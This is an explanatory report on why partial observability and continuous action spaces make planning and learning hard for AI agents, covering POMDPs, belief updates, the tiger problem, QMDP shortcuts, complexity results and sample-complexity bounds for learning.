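# Partial observability and continuous actions: why they are hard for AI agents and what they mean for reliability

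## What an agent can see and what it can do

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. A task is partially observable when the agent's information is not enough to determine what situation it is in. A task has a continuous action space when the agent must choose real-valued quantities, such as the force of a grip or the angle of a joint, instead of picking from a list. Chess has neither property, but clearing a kitchen table with a robot has both, because the robot cannot see into the closed dishwasher and its arm can take any position within a continuous range.

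Partial observability and continuous actions each make it harder for an agent to plan and learn, and each affects how far people can rely on the trained agent. A good record at board games is weak evidence of how an agent will perform when it can't see the whole situation and its movements aren't limited to a fixed set of options, as in most physical work.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which is built on the idea of a state. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) define a state as a description of the system at a particular point in time, and note that modellers usually let it capture everything relevant to the agent's decision, meaning everything that affects what happens next or the reward. The state of a thrown ball includes its velocity as well as its position, because position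 alone does not determine where the ball will be a moment later.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write an MDP as a list of four parts, (S, A, T, R):

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
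- R is the reward function. If the agent chooses action a in state s, it can expect an immediate reward of R(s, a), which is a single number.

The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, earlier states don't help predict the next state or the reward. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the world. If the recent past matters, the modeller can include the relevant part of it in the state, but this makes the set of states larger.

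A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has seen. In an MDP the agent sees the state, so the policy can be as simple as a table that lists one action for each state. How good a policy is depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent acts and is judged. With a fixed horizon, the best policy usually changes near the end, because an agent with one step left should choose the action with the highest immediate reward.

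For tasks with no natural end, Kaelbling and colleagues multiply a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The expected discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total of a run that has a 1 − γ chance of stopping after each step. If γ is 0.99, that run lasts 100 steps on average, and a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

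### What reaches the agent

In an MDP, there can be any amount of uncertainty about what an action will do, but the agent always knows its current state. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) illustrates what changes without that assumption by adapting an older textbook image of an MDP, a frog jumping from lily pad to lily pad. Monahan covers the pond in fog, so the frog no longer knows for certain which pad it is on.

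The model for the foggy pond is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It keeps the four parts of the MDP and adds two, which gives (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

- Ω is the set of observations, the things the agent can receive from its sensors or tools at one step.
- O is the observation function. O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has brought the world into state s′.

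The observation function O covers both missing and wrong information. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that must be in the mail room to tell whether mail has arrived, and whose sensors sometimes miss the mail even there. Observations can range from identifying the state exactly, in which case the POMDP is just an MDP, to carrying no information at all.

A policy for a POMDP cannot be a table that assigns an action to each state, because the agent does not know which state it is in. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) explains that even the best table assigning an action to each observation can perform arbitrarily badly, because states that require different actions may look identical. With such a table, a robot in an office building would have to do the same thing at every junction that looks the same, whichever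 floor it was on.

A better policy draws on the history, the full sequence of actions and observations so far. That is also how Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define the policy of an agent built on a language model: it takes in the history and gives out a probability for each possible next action. (An agent can also boil the history down to a belief state, the probability distribution over possible states given that history.)

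### Lists and continua

Li and colleagues call an action space discrete when the actions form a finite list, and continuous when they are vectors of real numbers, which the agent cannot enumerate. WebShop, a simulated online shop for testing agents, has a discrete space of searches and button clicks. RoboFactory, a test of several robots handling objects together, requires eight-dimensional joint control signals. In another of their examples, a simulated car takes real-valued steering and acceleration commands.

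A set of actions can be very large and still be discrete, meaning that each action is a separate item with nothing between it and the next. A click on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million possible targets. A language model that writes a reply of 100 tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500 possible replies, far too many to try.

In a continuous action space, there is always another action between any two, and similar actions usually have similar effects. Pushing a box slightly harder tends to move it slightly further, so an agent that has tried two forces has learned something about the forces in between. In text, by contrast, changing one token can turn "keep the file" into "delete the file". But a small change in a continuous action can also have a very different effect, such as when slightly more force tips a glass over instead of sliding it.

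Continuous actions are also different from continuous states, and a task can have either without the other. The angle of a balancing pole is a real number, but if the motor can only push fully left or fully right, the task has just two actions. A seller who may name any price for a single item has a continuum of actions but, as far as the item goes, only two states, sold and unsold.

### Where familiar tasks fall

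| | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| **State visible** | Go | Balancing a pole on a cart, with every quantity measured |
| **State hidden** | Poker; a web agent | A household robot |

A Go player can see every stone on the board, and on each turn either plays on one of at most 361 points or passes. Earlier positions also matter because a rule restricts repeating them, but both players know the history of the game. A poker player also chooses from a short list of actions (fold, call, or raise by a whole number of chips), but can't see the other players' cards or the order of the deck.

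In the pole-balancing task, four numbers make up the state: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole. The action is a push of any strength in either direction. A household robot can also push and turn by any amount, but it cannot see what is behind the cupboard door or how full the milk carton is.

A web agent, a program that uses websites on a person's behalf, is like a poker player in that it has discrete actions and incomplete information. It clicks, types and scrolls, but most of the site is hidden from it, including the database, the pages it has not opened and the changes other users are making. Li and colleagues give the example of WebArena, a set of working websites for testing such agents, where the agent sees only the tab in focus or a limited part of the page and has to infer the rest from its history.

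These placements depend on the equipment as much as on the task. Without the pole's speed sensors, the balancing task moves to the bottom row, because a single reading of the angle does not show which way the pole is falling. If the household robot has a fixed menu of commands, it moves to the left column. ALFWorld, another test that Li and colleagues describe, takes roughly this approach, giving an agent a finite set of text commands for household tasks. If the robot is a real one, some other part of the system still has to turn "open the fridge" into continuous movements of an arm.

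The bottom right cell is why this report treats the two conditions together. A machine that does physical work normally has both problems, because cameras have a limited view, objects block one another, and motors take real-valued commands. Li and colleagues cite EmbodiedBench, a test for agents that use camera images to act in simulated 3D scenes, as an example of both partial observability and continuous action. Jansen's (2024) lecture slides, *Decision under Uncertainty*, list continuous state and action spaces and partial information among the major open challenges of the field.

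The two problems also make each other worse. If a gripper closes a few millimetres off target, it changes the state slightly, and the camera may not show the change.

### Randomness, unknown rules and opponents

Partial observability is uncertainty about the state of the environment, one of four kinds of uncertainty that Mykel Kochenderfer, whose work includes aircraft collision avoidance, names in the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022). The other three are uncertainty about the effects of one's own actions, about how others will respond, and about one's model of how the world works.

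The transition function T accounts for randomness in the effects of actions. The office robot of Boutilier and colleagues might succeed in moving to the next room 90% of the time and stay put otherwise. If it always knows which room it is in, it still faces an ordinary MDP. Similarly, backgammon players can't predict the dice but can see the whole board. State can also be hidden when movement isn't random. Cassandra and colleagues use a row of four cells, one of them a goal, in which the agent's steps left and right never fail. The agent starts in any of the other three cells, which look alike, so it doesn't know which way to go.

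Not knowing the rules is a separate problem from not seeing the state. Someone new to a board game can see every piece and still have no idea what a move will do. In Monahan's definition of a POMDP, the decision maker knows every element of the model, including how likely each observation is in each state, and lacks only the current state. Real agents seldom start with that much knowledge. A modeller can treat the unknown rules as a hidden part of the state that never changes, but the set of states then grows to include every set of rules the agent thinks possible.

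Opponents make a task harder even when nothing is hidden, as in Go, where the whole board is visible. If the opponent plays by a fixed rule, the agent can treat its replies as part of T. This no longer works if the opponent learns, because the same move in the same position stops leading to the same distribution of replies. Poker combines a random deal, hidden cards and adaptive opponents, so it is a poor example for separating their effects.

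### Why Go and Atari came first

The best-known successes of game-playing agents came in the top left cell or close to it, and the usual way of computing a policy helps to explain why. Kaelbling and colleagues set out value iteration, an algorithm that repeats one step for every state:

V_t(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V_{t−1}(s′) ]

The value of being in state s with t steps left is the value of the best action there, where an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. To use these values, an agent has to know which state it is in and be able to compare the actions and choose the best one.

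A Go player can see the whole board and list every legal move, so DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, could search forward from the exact position. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent estimated a value for each of at most 18 joystick actions and chose the action with the highest value. A single Atari frame does not show which way a ball is travelling, so DeepMind gave the network the last four frames, which supplied most of the missing information.

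The games were still hard. Go has around 10^170 legal positions, too many for any program to run value iteration over all of them. But that difficulty is separate from partial observability, where the agent can't be sure which state it is in.

### From control theory to AI

Control theorists and statisticians studied hidden state well before AI researchers did. Monahan traces the control of random processes with incomplete information to Shiryaev and Dynkin, and credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP model. Åström (1965) treated the problem as finite-horizon control in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, as did Aoki at about the same time. Åström's article followed a technical paper with nearly the same title that IBM's Nordic Laboratory published in 1964.

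The theory also covered continuous actions early on, when Sawaragi and Yoshikawa extended it to uncountable sets of actions. According to Monahan, Sondik was the first to address and resolve the problem of computing solutions. The applications in Monahan's survey come from operations research, the mathematics of running organisations, and include machine maintenance, quality control and internal auditing.

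Meanwhile, classical AI planners assumed a known starting state and actions whose effects were certain. Most systems that did allow for ignorance marked facts as either known or unknown. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent that is fairly sure of the combination to a lock might sensibly try it before looking it up. Probabilities over states can express this partial confidence, which a known-or-unknown scheme cannot.

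Cassandra and two colleagues brought the POMDP to the main American AI conference in 1994, along with a new algorithm for solving it. The largest problem they tried had 23 states, 4 actions and 11 observations, and took less than half an hour to solve. Four years later, they reported that the algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. They had used approximation to find a very good solution to a hallway navigation problem with 89 states.

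## Belief states and the value of looking before acting

The POMDP methods of the 1990s, like most later ones, divide an agent's work into two parts. The first computes the belief state b, where b(s) is the probability of state s. The second uses b to choose an action.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps only a single best guess at the state loses track of how uncertain it is, and that this uncertainty often affects what it should do next. A robot that is 99% sure it is on the fourth floor should drive straight to its target office. If it is only 40% sure, the fourth floor may still be its best guess, but it should probably stop and read a sign.

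### Updating a belief

After each action and observation, the agent updates its belief with the Bayes filter, which has two steps:

- **Prediction:** b̄(s′) = Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s)
- **Correction:** b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Pr(o | b, a)

In the prediction step, the agent calculates how likely each state is after its action a, before using the new observation. In the correction step, it multiplies each state's probability by how likely the observation o would be in that state. It then divides by Pr(o | b, a), the overall probability of that observation, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

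Kaelbling and colleagues apply the filter to the row of four cells described earlier, with the goal in the third cell, but now the agent's steps can fail. Each step goes in the intended direction 90% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise, and an agent that walks into a wall stays put. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal cells. It tries twice to step east and doesn't see the goal either time.

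| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Goal | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| First step east, prediction | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| First step east, correction | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Second step east, correction | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

After two steps without seeing the goal, the agent is 74% sure that it is at the eastern end, because it would probably have reached the goal if it had started anywhere else. It can't rule out the other cells, since both steps might have failed.

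The agent needs both steps of the filter. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step. Without that step, the agent's beliefs are wrong whenever an action can change the state.

### From beliefs back to an MDP

The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that once the agent has its current belief, the history adds no information about the current state. The next reward and observation depend on the past only through the current state, and the filter computes the new belief from only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. Two agents with the same belief therefore face the same prospects even if their histories differ, and neither needs to store its history.

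This holds only if the agent's T and O are correct. A robot whose model overstates the accuracy of its camera will become too confident in what it sees, and its belief will no longer be a reliable summary of its history.

An agent may not know the state of the world, but it always knows its own belief. This means that a POMDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP, the belief MDP, in which the belief plays the part of the state. The actions stay the same, and the reward for taking action a with belief b is the average over the possible states:

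ρ(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a)

Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the agent can't earn reward just by believing it is in a good state, because a filter with a correct model gives each state its true probability. This makes ρ the reward the agent can really expect.

The value of a belief then satisfies the Bellman equation, the long-run form of the value iteration step for ordinary MDPs:

V*(b) = max over a of [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) V*(b_ao) ]

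Here b_ao is the belief that the filter produces after action a and observation o. As in an ordinary MDP, the agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, but it averages the future value over the observations it might receive instead of the states it might reach.

The price of this rewriting is that the new MDP has infinitely many states. With two hidden states, the belief is a number between 0 and 1. With three it is a point in a triangle, and with the 89 states of the hallway problem it takes 88 numbers to specify. (Exact planning over beliefs is intractable in general, as the next section explains.)

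### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the theory with a two-state problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and leaves the tiger where it is. It hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side 15% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind one of the two doors at random and the game continues.

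If the agent believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. At the start p is 0.5, so opening either door is worth −45.

Suppose the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. The prediction step changes nothing, because listening doesn't move the tiger. The correction step gives:

p = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

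Opening the right-hand door now has an expected value of −6.5. The agent is probably right about where the tiger is, but because the penalty is ten times the reward, the agent has to be about 91% sure to break even.

A second growl on the left raises p to about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, it cancels the first and p goes back to 0.5. All that matters is how many more growls the agent has heard on one side than on the other:

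| Lead of one side over the other | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Value of opening the opposite door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

When Kaelbling and colleagues solved the problem for a long horizon, the best policy was to keep listening until the agent had heard two more growls from one side than the other, then open the door on the side with fewer growls. Waiting for a lead of three is safer but takes longer. Counting each listen and each opening as a step, the agent earns on average about 1.08 per step with a lead of two and 0.98 with a lead of three. If it opens a door after a single growl, it loses 3.75 per step on average.

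How long the agent should listen depends on how accurately it hears. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy from 85% to 65%, the agent had to hear the tiger behind one door five more times than behind the other before opening a door.

Whether the agent should listen also depends on how many steps are left. With two steps left, the best policy is to listen, even if the agent is already almost certain where the tiger is. If the agent opened a door now, the tiger would move and the agent would have no idea where it was on the last step, so it does better to wait until then to open a door.

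### What a growl is worth

*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information as the expected increase in future reward from taking an information-gathering action instead of the alternatives. Listening brings no reward in itself, so it can help only by changing what the agent does later.

A shorter version of the tiger game shows this exactly. Suppose the agent must open one door, after which the game ends:

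- If it opens a door without listening, it can expect −45.
- If it listens once and then opens the better door, it can expect −6.5, less 1 for listening. The growl was worth 38.5 and cost 1.
- If it must listen exactly twice before opening, there is a 74.5% chance that the growls agree and the door is worth 6.7, and a 25.5% chance that they disagree and it is worth −45. The average is −6.5 again, so the second growl was worth nothing.

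The second growl is worthless here because it can't improve the agent's choice of door. If it matches the first, the agent opens the door it would have opened anyway. If it doesn't match, the two doors are equally good, so the agent gains nothing by switching.

If the agent can listen as many times as it likes, it can wait until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. It then listens about 2.7 times on average, and its average net reward is about 4.0. The second growl is now worth hearing, although it is no more accurate than before, because the agent can listen again if the first two conflict instead of guessing.

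The same point can be seen by plotting the value of the better door in the short game against p. The graph is a V, with 10 at each end and −45 in the middle. Listening replaces the agent's current belief with one of two new beliefs, whose average is the old one. The average value of the new beliefs is higher than the value of the old belief if they fall on different arms of the V, and equal to it if they fall on the same arm, because each arm is a straight line.

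Kaelbling and colleagues show that this picture holds for every POMDP with a finite horizon. The value of any fixed plan is a straight line (or a flat surface, with more states) over the possible beliefs, and the value of acting optimally is the upper edge of these lines. This edge never bends downwards, so free information can't make the agent worse off on average. A single observation can still be bad news, and the agent can still lose more reward by gathering information than it gains from having it.

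Few actions are as purely informative as listening. A POMDP makes no formal distinction between acting to change the world and acting to learn about it, and Kaelbling and colleagues note that most actions do some of both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also delays its arrival, and a robot that drives into a dead end also learns that the road doesn't go through.

### Shortcuts that skip the looking

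Keeping a belief and planning over it is expensive, so designers have tried several shortcuts.

The simplest approach is to act on the latest observation alone. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan show how badly this can perform in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994). Their example has two states that look identical and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and switches to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves the state unchanged. The rewarded action is different in the two states.

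With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that can see the state earns a total reward of 10. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same action gets at best one reward of 1 followed by a loss of 1 at every later step, for a total of −8. An agent that chooses by coin toss at each step has an expected total of 0. An agent that alternates between the two actions earns at least 8, because after at most one mistake it always chooses the right action. Remembering its last action therefore lets the agent recover most of the reward it lost by not seeing the state.

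In an example from Kaelbling (1996), an agent trying to reach a printer takes infinitely many steps on average under any fixed rule based only on the latest observation. But according to *Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State* (Hasinoff, 2003), there is an important class of problems where the best memoryless policy, meaning one that uses only the latest observation, is nearly optimal even though the agent sees little. Memoryless policies do worst when the agent has to take actions specifically to gather information. In the tiger problem, an agent that acts on the first growl it hears loses 7.5 per round. GPT-4o played this way when Chattopadhayay and Halder gave it only the latest observation.

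Another shortcut is to keep the belief but act as if the most likely state were certain. Hasinoff describes this as the simplest way to combine a belief with a solution to the underlying MDP. It fails in the tiger problem because an agent that treats its best guess about the tiger's location as certain has no reason to listen, so it opens a door immediately.

QMDP is a less crude method, from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It has two stages. The designer first solves the underlying MDP as if the state were visible, which gives a value Q_MDP(s, a) for each action in each state. The agent then chooses the action with the highest average value under its belief:

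max over a of Σ_s b(s) Q_MDP(s, a)

QMDP accounts for the agent's current uncertainty but assumes that this uncertainty will be gone after the next action. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) notes that QMDP therefore gives an upper bound on the true value. It also notes that QMDP takes much less computation than solving the full POMDP but is poorly suited to problems where the agent has to gather information.

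The tiger problem shows how far off the bound can be. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that always knew where the tiger was would earn 10 at every step, or 200 in total. QMDP values the starting belief at 189, which is the reward of -1 for listening once plus the discounted value of always knowing the tiger's location afterwards. The best policy is worth about 19.4 from the same belief.

Even so, an agent using QMDP plays the standard game perfectly. Comparing the penalty for listening, 1, with the immediate value of opening a door is enough to make it listen until it has a lead of two. But it listens only because listening has the smallest expected penalty while it is unsure. If it can also wait, with no penalty and no new information, QMDP values waiting at 190 and listening at 189, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. With the less accurate hearing, it makes a mistake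 even without the option to wait, opening a door at a lead of four when it should listen until the lead is five.

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) compares QMDP, which assumes the agent will soon know everything whatever it does, with hindsight optimisation, a related method that assumes the agent's uncertainty can never change. Under either assumption, the agent has no reason to take an action just to gain information.

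Planners that account for the value of information can still underestimate it when they are short of time. POMCP estimates the value of each action by simulating many possible futures. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* explains that, given unlimited time, POMCP will gather information whenever that is the best action. With limited time, it tends to focus its simulations on actions that bring rewards sooner. Gathering information only appears worthwhile in a simulation if the simulated agent then makes good use of what it saw, which may take a very particular sequence of actions.

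### Can the history be the state?

A modeller can turn a POMDP into an ordinary MDP by treating the agent's history as the state. The agent always knows its own history, which contains everything it could use to predict what comes next. One could therefore argue that hidden state is only a result of how the modeller describes the problem.

This is formally correct. Chattopadhayay and Halder similarly observe that a policy based on the full history can do anything a policy based on the belief can do, since the belief can be calculated from the history.

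But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With |A| actions and |Ω| observations, there are (|A| × |Ω|)^t histories of length t. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, which gives about 3.7 × 10^15 histories after 20 steps. No history repeats within a run, because each step lengthens the history. An agent that treats every history as a separate state can't apply what it learned in one to another, even when the difference between them is irrelevant.

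Beliefs help because they group histories that call for the same action. After listening 20 times, an agent could have any of about a million histories, but only one of 21 beliefs. To play the long game well, it only has to remember which side is ahead and whether the lead is one or two.

An agent can also limit the number of states by keeping only its recent observations, which worked for DeepMind's Atari agent, which saw the last four frames. But Hasinoff points out that the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of observations kept, and a window of any fixed length will miss something important that happened just before it. A small summary of the history doesn't always exist, either. Kaelbling and colleagues report that some problems with only two states require the agent to count without limit to act optimally.

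The objection is right that "hidden" describes the relationship between an agent and a model, and that a modeller can always choose a model in which nothing is hidden. But that model is no easier to solve, because the agent still has to work out which differences between its histories matter.

### Predictions instead of hidden states

A weakness of belief states is that someone has to specify the possible hidden states. These are obvious in the tiger problem, but a robot in an unfamiliar building has only its record of actions and observations to work from.

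In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed an alternative called the predictive state representation, which describes the agent's situation entirely by the probabilities of things the agent could observe. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "listen and hear left, then listen and hear left again". The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of tests is sufficient if the agent can use their predictions to calculate the prediction for every other test.

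In the tiger problem, two tests are enough to predict what the agent will hear when it listens. Let x be the probability that the agent will hear the tiger on the left if it listens, and y the probability that it will hear it on the right. The probability of hearing it on the left twice in a row is then 0.8725x − 0.1275y. At the start, x and y are both 0.5, so this probability is 0.3725.

The agent can also update its predictions without tracking the tiger's location. After it hears a growl on the left, the new value of x is the probability of two growls on the left divided by the probability of one, 0.3725 / 0.5 = 0.745. The Bayes filter gives the same answer using the hidden state, since a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left implies a 74.5% chance that the next growl will come from the left. To choose a door, the agent must also predict rewards, which the modeller can allow by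 including the reward in the observation.

This approach needs no more numbers than the belief state does. Any POMDP with a finite number of states has a sufficient set of tests that is no larger than the number of states. Every other prediction is a weighted sum of the predictions for those tests, as in the tiger example.

The main advantage is that the agent can check its predictions against experience. It can count how often it hears a growl on the left after listening, but it has to open the door to find out whether the tiger was there. It is hard to find a sufficient set of tests and learn the weights from limited data. Like beliefs, the predictions vary continuously, so planning with them also has to handle infinitely many possible situations.

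## How much harder planning and learning become when the state is hidden

The agent in the tiger problem knows how accurately it hears and the rewards for opening each door, so it only has to compute a good policy from this model, which is planning. An agent that doesn't know T, O or R must also find out how its environment behaves by acting in it, which is learning. Researchers measure the difficulty of planning in computing time and memory, and the difficulty of learning in samples, usually the number of episodes (complete runs of the task) the agent needs before its policy is close to the best one.

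Hidden state makes both harder, but for different reasons, and some problems are trivial to plan but almost impossible to learn.

### The curses of history and dimensionality

A planner for a POMDP can work with histories or with beliefs. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) explains why either approach can take exponential time.

A planner that works with histories faces the curse of history. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a complete plan needs an action for each one. In the tiger problem, a five-step plan has to cover 31 situations: the start, the two possible first observations, the four possible pairs of observations, and so on. With three actions to choose from in each situation, there are 3^31 plans, or about 6 × 10^14. For ten steps there are about 10^488.

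A planner that works with beliefs faces the curse of dimensionality. There are infinitely many beliefs, so the planner might consider only a grid of them, such as those in which every probability is a multiple of 0.1. This grid has 11 points with two states, 66 with three, 92,378 with ten, and about 1.4 × 10^13 with the 89 states of the hallway problem, even though steps of 0.1 are coarse.

### Planning when the model is known

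Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the necessary time or memory grows with the size of the problem. Hidden state moves planning into much harder classes:

| Planning problem | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for an MDP | Polynomial time | The time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size |
| Best plan with no observations, finite horizon | NP-complete | Among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time |
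| Best memoryless policy for a POMDP | NP-hard | At least as hard as an NP-complete problem |
| Best policy for a POMDP, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | Among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| Whether any policy for a POMDP beats a given value, infinite horizon | Undecidable | No algorithm can give the right answer in every case |

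Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder.

Methods such as value iteration can solve MDPs in polynomial time. Dobson and colleagues estimate that this takes about K^4 operations when the horizon, the number of states and the number of actions are each at most K, because at each step the planner goes through every combination of state, action and next state. With K = 100, that is 100 million operations, which a laptop can do in about a second.

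But K can itself be enormous, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe them, as Boutilier and colleagues warn. Their office robot's world has five possible locations, five levels of tidiness in the lab, and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee, which gives 5 × 5 × 2^4 = 400 states. Ten more yes-or-no facts would make it 409,600. An MDP can therefore be too large to solve in practice, as Go is, even though planning takes only polynomial time in the number of states.

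Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the agent has partial observations and NP-complete when it has none. Planning is easier for an agent that sees nothing because its plan is a list of actions, one per step. A good list may be hard to find, but a computer can check a proposed list quickly by running the prediction step of the Bayes filter and adding up the expected rewards. An agent with observations can do better than a blind one, but its plan has to branch on everything it might see, so just writing the plan down can take exponential space.

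Planning in advance doesn't avoid the problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, for some POMDPs, an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while it acts, even after unlimited computation beforehand. A manufacturer therefore could not, in general, compute the best policy at the factory and load it into a small robot.

Planning is still hard in the worst case even if a slightly worse policy is acceptable. The 1987 proof left open whether a planner could efficiently get within a fixed distance of the best value, according to *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022). Later researchers proved that getting that close is PSPACE-hard too.

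A designer might instead settle for the best memoryless policy because it is short enough to write down. Golowich and colleagues note that finding it is still NP-hard. With 4 actions and 11 observations, as in the largest problem that Cassandra and colleagues tried, a computer could test all of the roughly 4.2 million memoryless policies, but with 50 observations there would be about 10^30.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm, however long it runs, can always determine whether a POMDP has a policy worth more than a given amount over an infinite horizon. Their later article, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), covers discounted, undiscounted and average rewards. Rintanen notes in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* (2001) that the result also holds for agents with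 no observations.

This matters less in practice when rewards are discounted. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the total is at most 100. Rewards after about step 460 add at most 1 to that total, so a planner that looks only 460 steps ahead can get within 1 of the best value. This finite problem may still take far too long to solve, but it is decidable. The 2003 article accordingly claims that approximation is undecidable only for undiscounted objectives.

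### Learning to open a lock that doesn't click

The standard example of a problem that is hard to learn is a combination lock. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) uses a version taken from earlier work. The hidden state is either "good" or "bad". The agent starts in the good state and stays there as long as it chooses the correct action at each step. A single wrong action moves it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it ends the episode in the good state, and nothing otherwise.

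Suppose there are 4 actions and the combination is 20 actions long. If the agent can see the state, it can learn the combination one action at a time. It tries an action, sees at once whether it is still in the good state, and if it isn't, starts again with a different action. It has at most 4 actions to test at each of 20 steps, so 80 attempts are always enough.

If the agent can't see the state, both states look the same until the end. A failed attempt shows only that at least one of the 20 actions was wrong, so it rules out just one of the 4^20, or about 1.1 × 10^12, possible sequences. A simulator running a million attempts per second could try them all in about two weeks. With 30 actions, it would take more than 36,000 years.

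Planning for the lock is easy if the agent knows T, because it can read the combination from T. The only hard part is learning T, because each episode gives the agent almost no information. More computing power between attempts doesn't make up for that missing information.

For some POMDPs with just two hidden states at each step, any algorithm needs at least A^Ω(H) episodes to have an even chance of learning a near-optimal policy. Here A is the number of actions, H is the horizon, and Ω(H) means "at least a constant multiple of H". *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that a polynomial number of episodes is always enough in an MDP.

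The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, including those that train neural networks, but only if the agent starts with no information about the combination. An agent that knew the owner's habits could try likely combinations first, and one that had watched someone open the lock could enter the same combination.

### What a faint click is worth

The lock becomes much easier if the agent gets even poor information about the state. An example is a sensor that reports "good" or "bad" after every action and is right 85% of the time, the same accuracy as the agent's hearing in the tiger problem.

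The agent can again work out the combination one action at a time, but it must now repeat each test. If it tries each action 21 times and goes with the majority of the sensor's reports, its chance of misjudging any given action is less than 1 in 10,000. With 4 actions and 20 steps, this takes 80 × 21 = 1,680 attempts, and the agent is more than 99% likely to get the whole combination right. With a sensor that is right only 51% of the time, the same method takes about 2.7 million attempts, still far fewer than 10^12.

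Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a general condition. A POMDP is weakly revealing if different mixtures of hidden states lead to measurably different distributions of observations. Formally, the matrix of observation probabilities, with one column per state, must have a smallest singular value of at least some α > 0. The smallest singular value is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale a vector's length, so when it is near zero, some difference between states almost disappears in the observations. It is 0.7 for the 85% sensor, 0.02 for the 51% sensor, and 0 for a lock with no click.

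They prove that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy for any weakly revealing POMDP in a number of episodes that is polynomial in the horizon, 1/α, and the numbers of states, actions and observations. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Keep every model that explains the episodes so far almost as well as the best-fitting model does.
2. Of these, find the model in which the agent could earn the most, and work out the best policy for it.
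3. Follow that policy for one episode and add the result to the data.

The agent earns a high reward if the optimistic model is right. Otherwise, the new episode tends to be evidence against the model, and the agent eventually discards it. The algorithm's weakness is its second step, which requires solving the whole planning problem for many possible models. Liu and colleagues call their algorithm computationally inefficient for this reason. It needs few episodes, but the computation between them can take exponential time.

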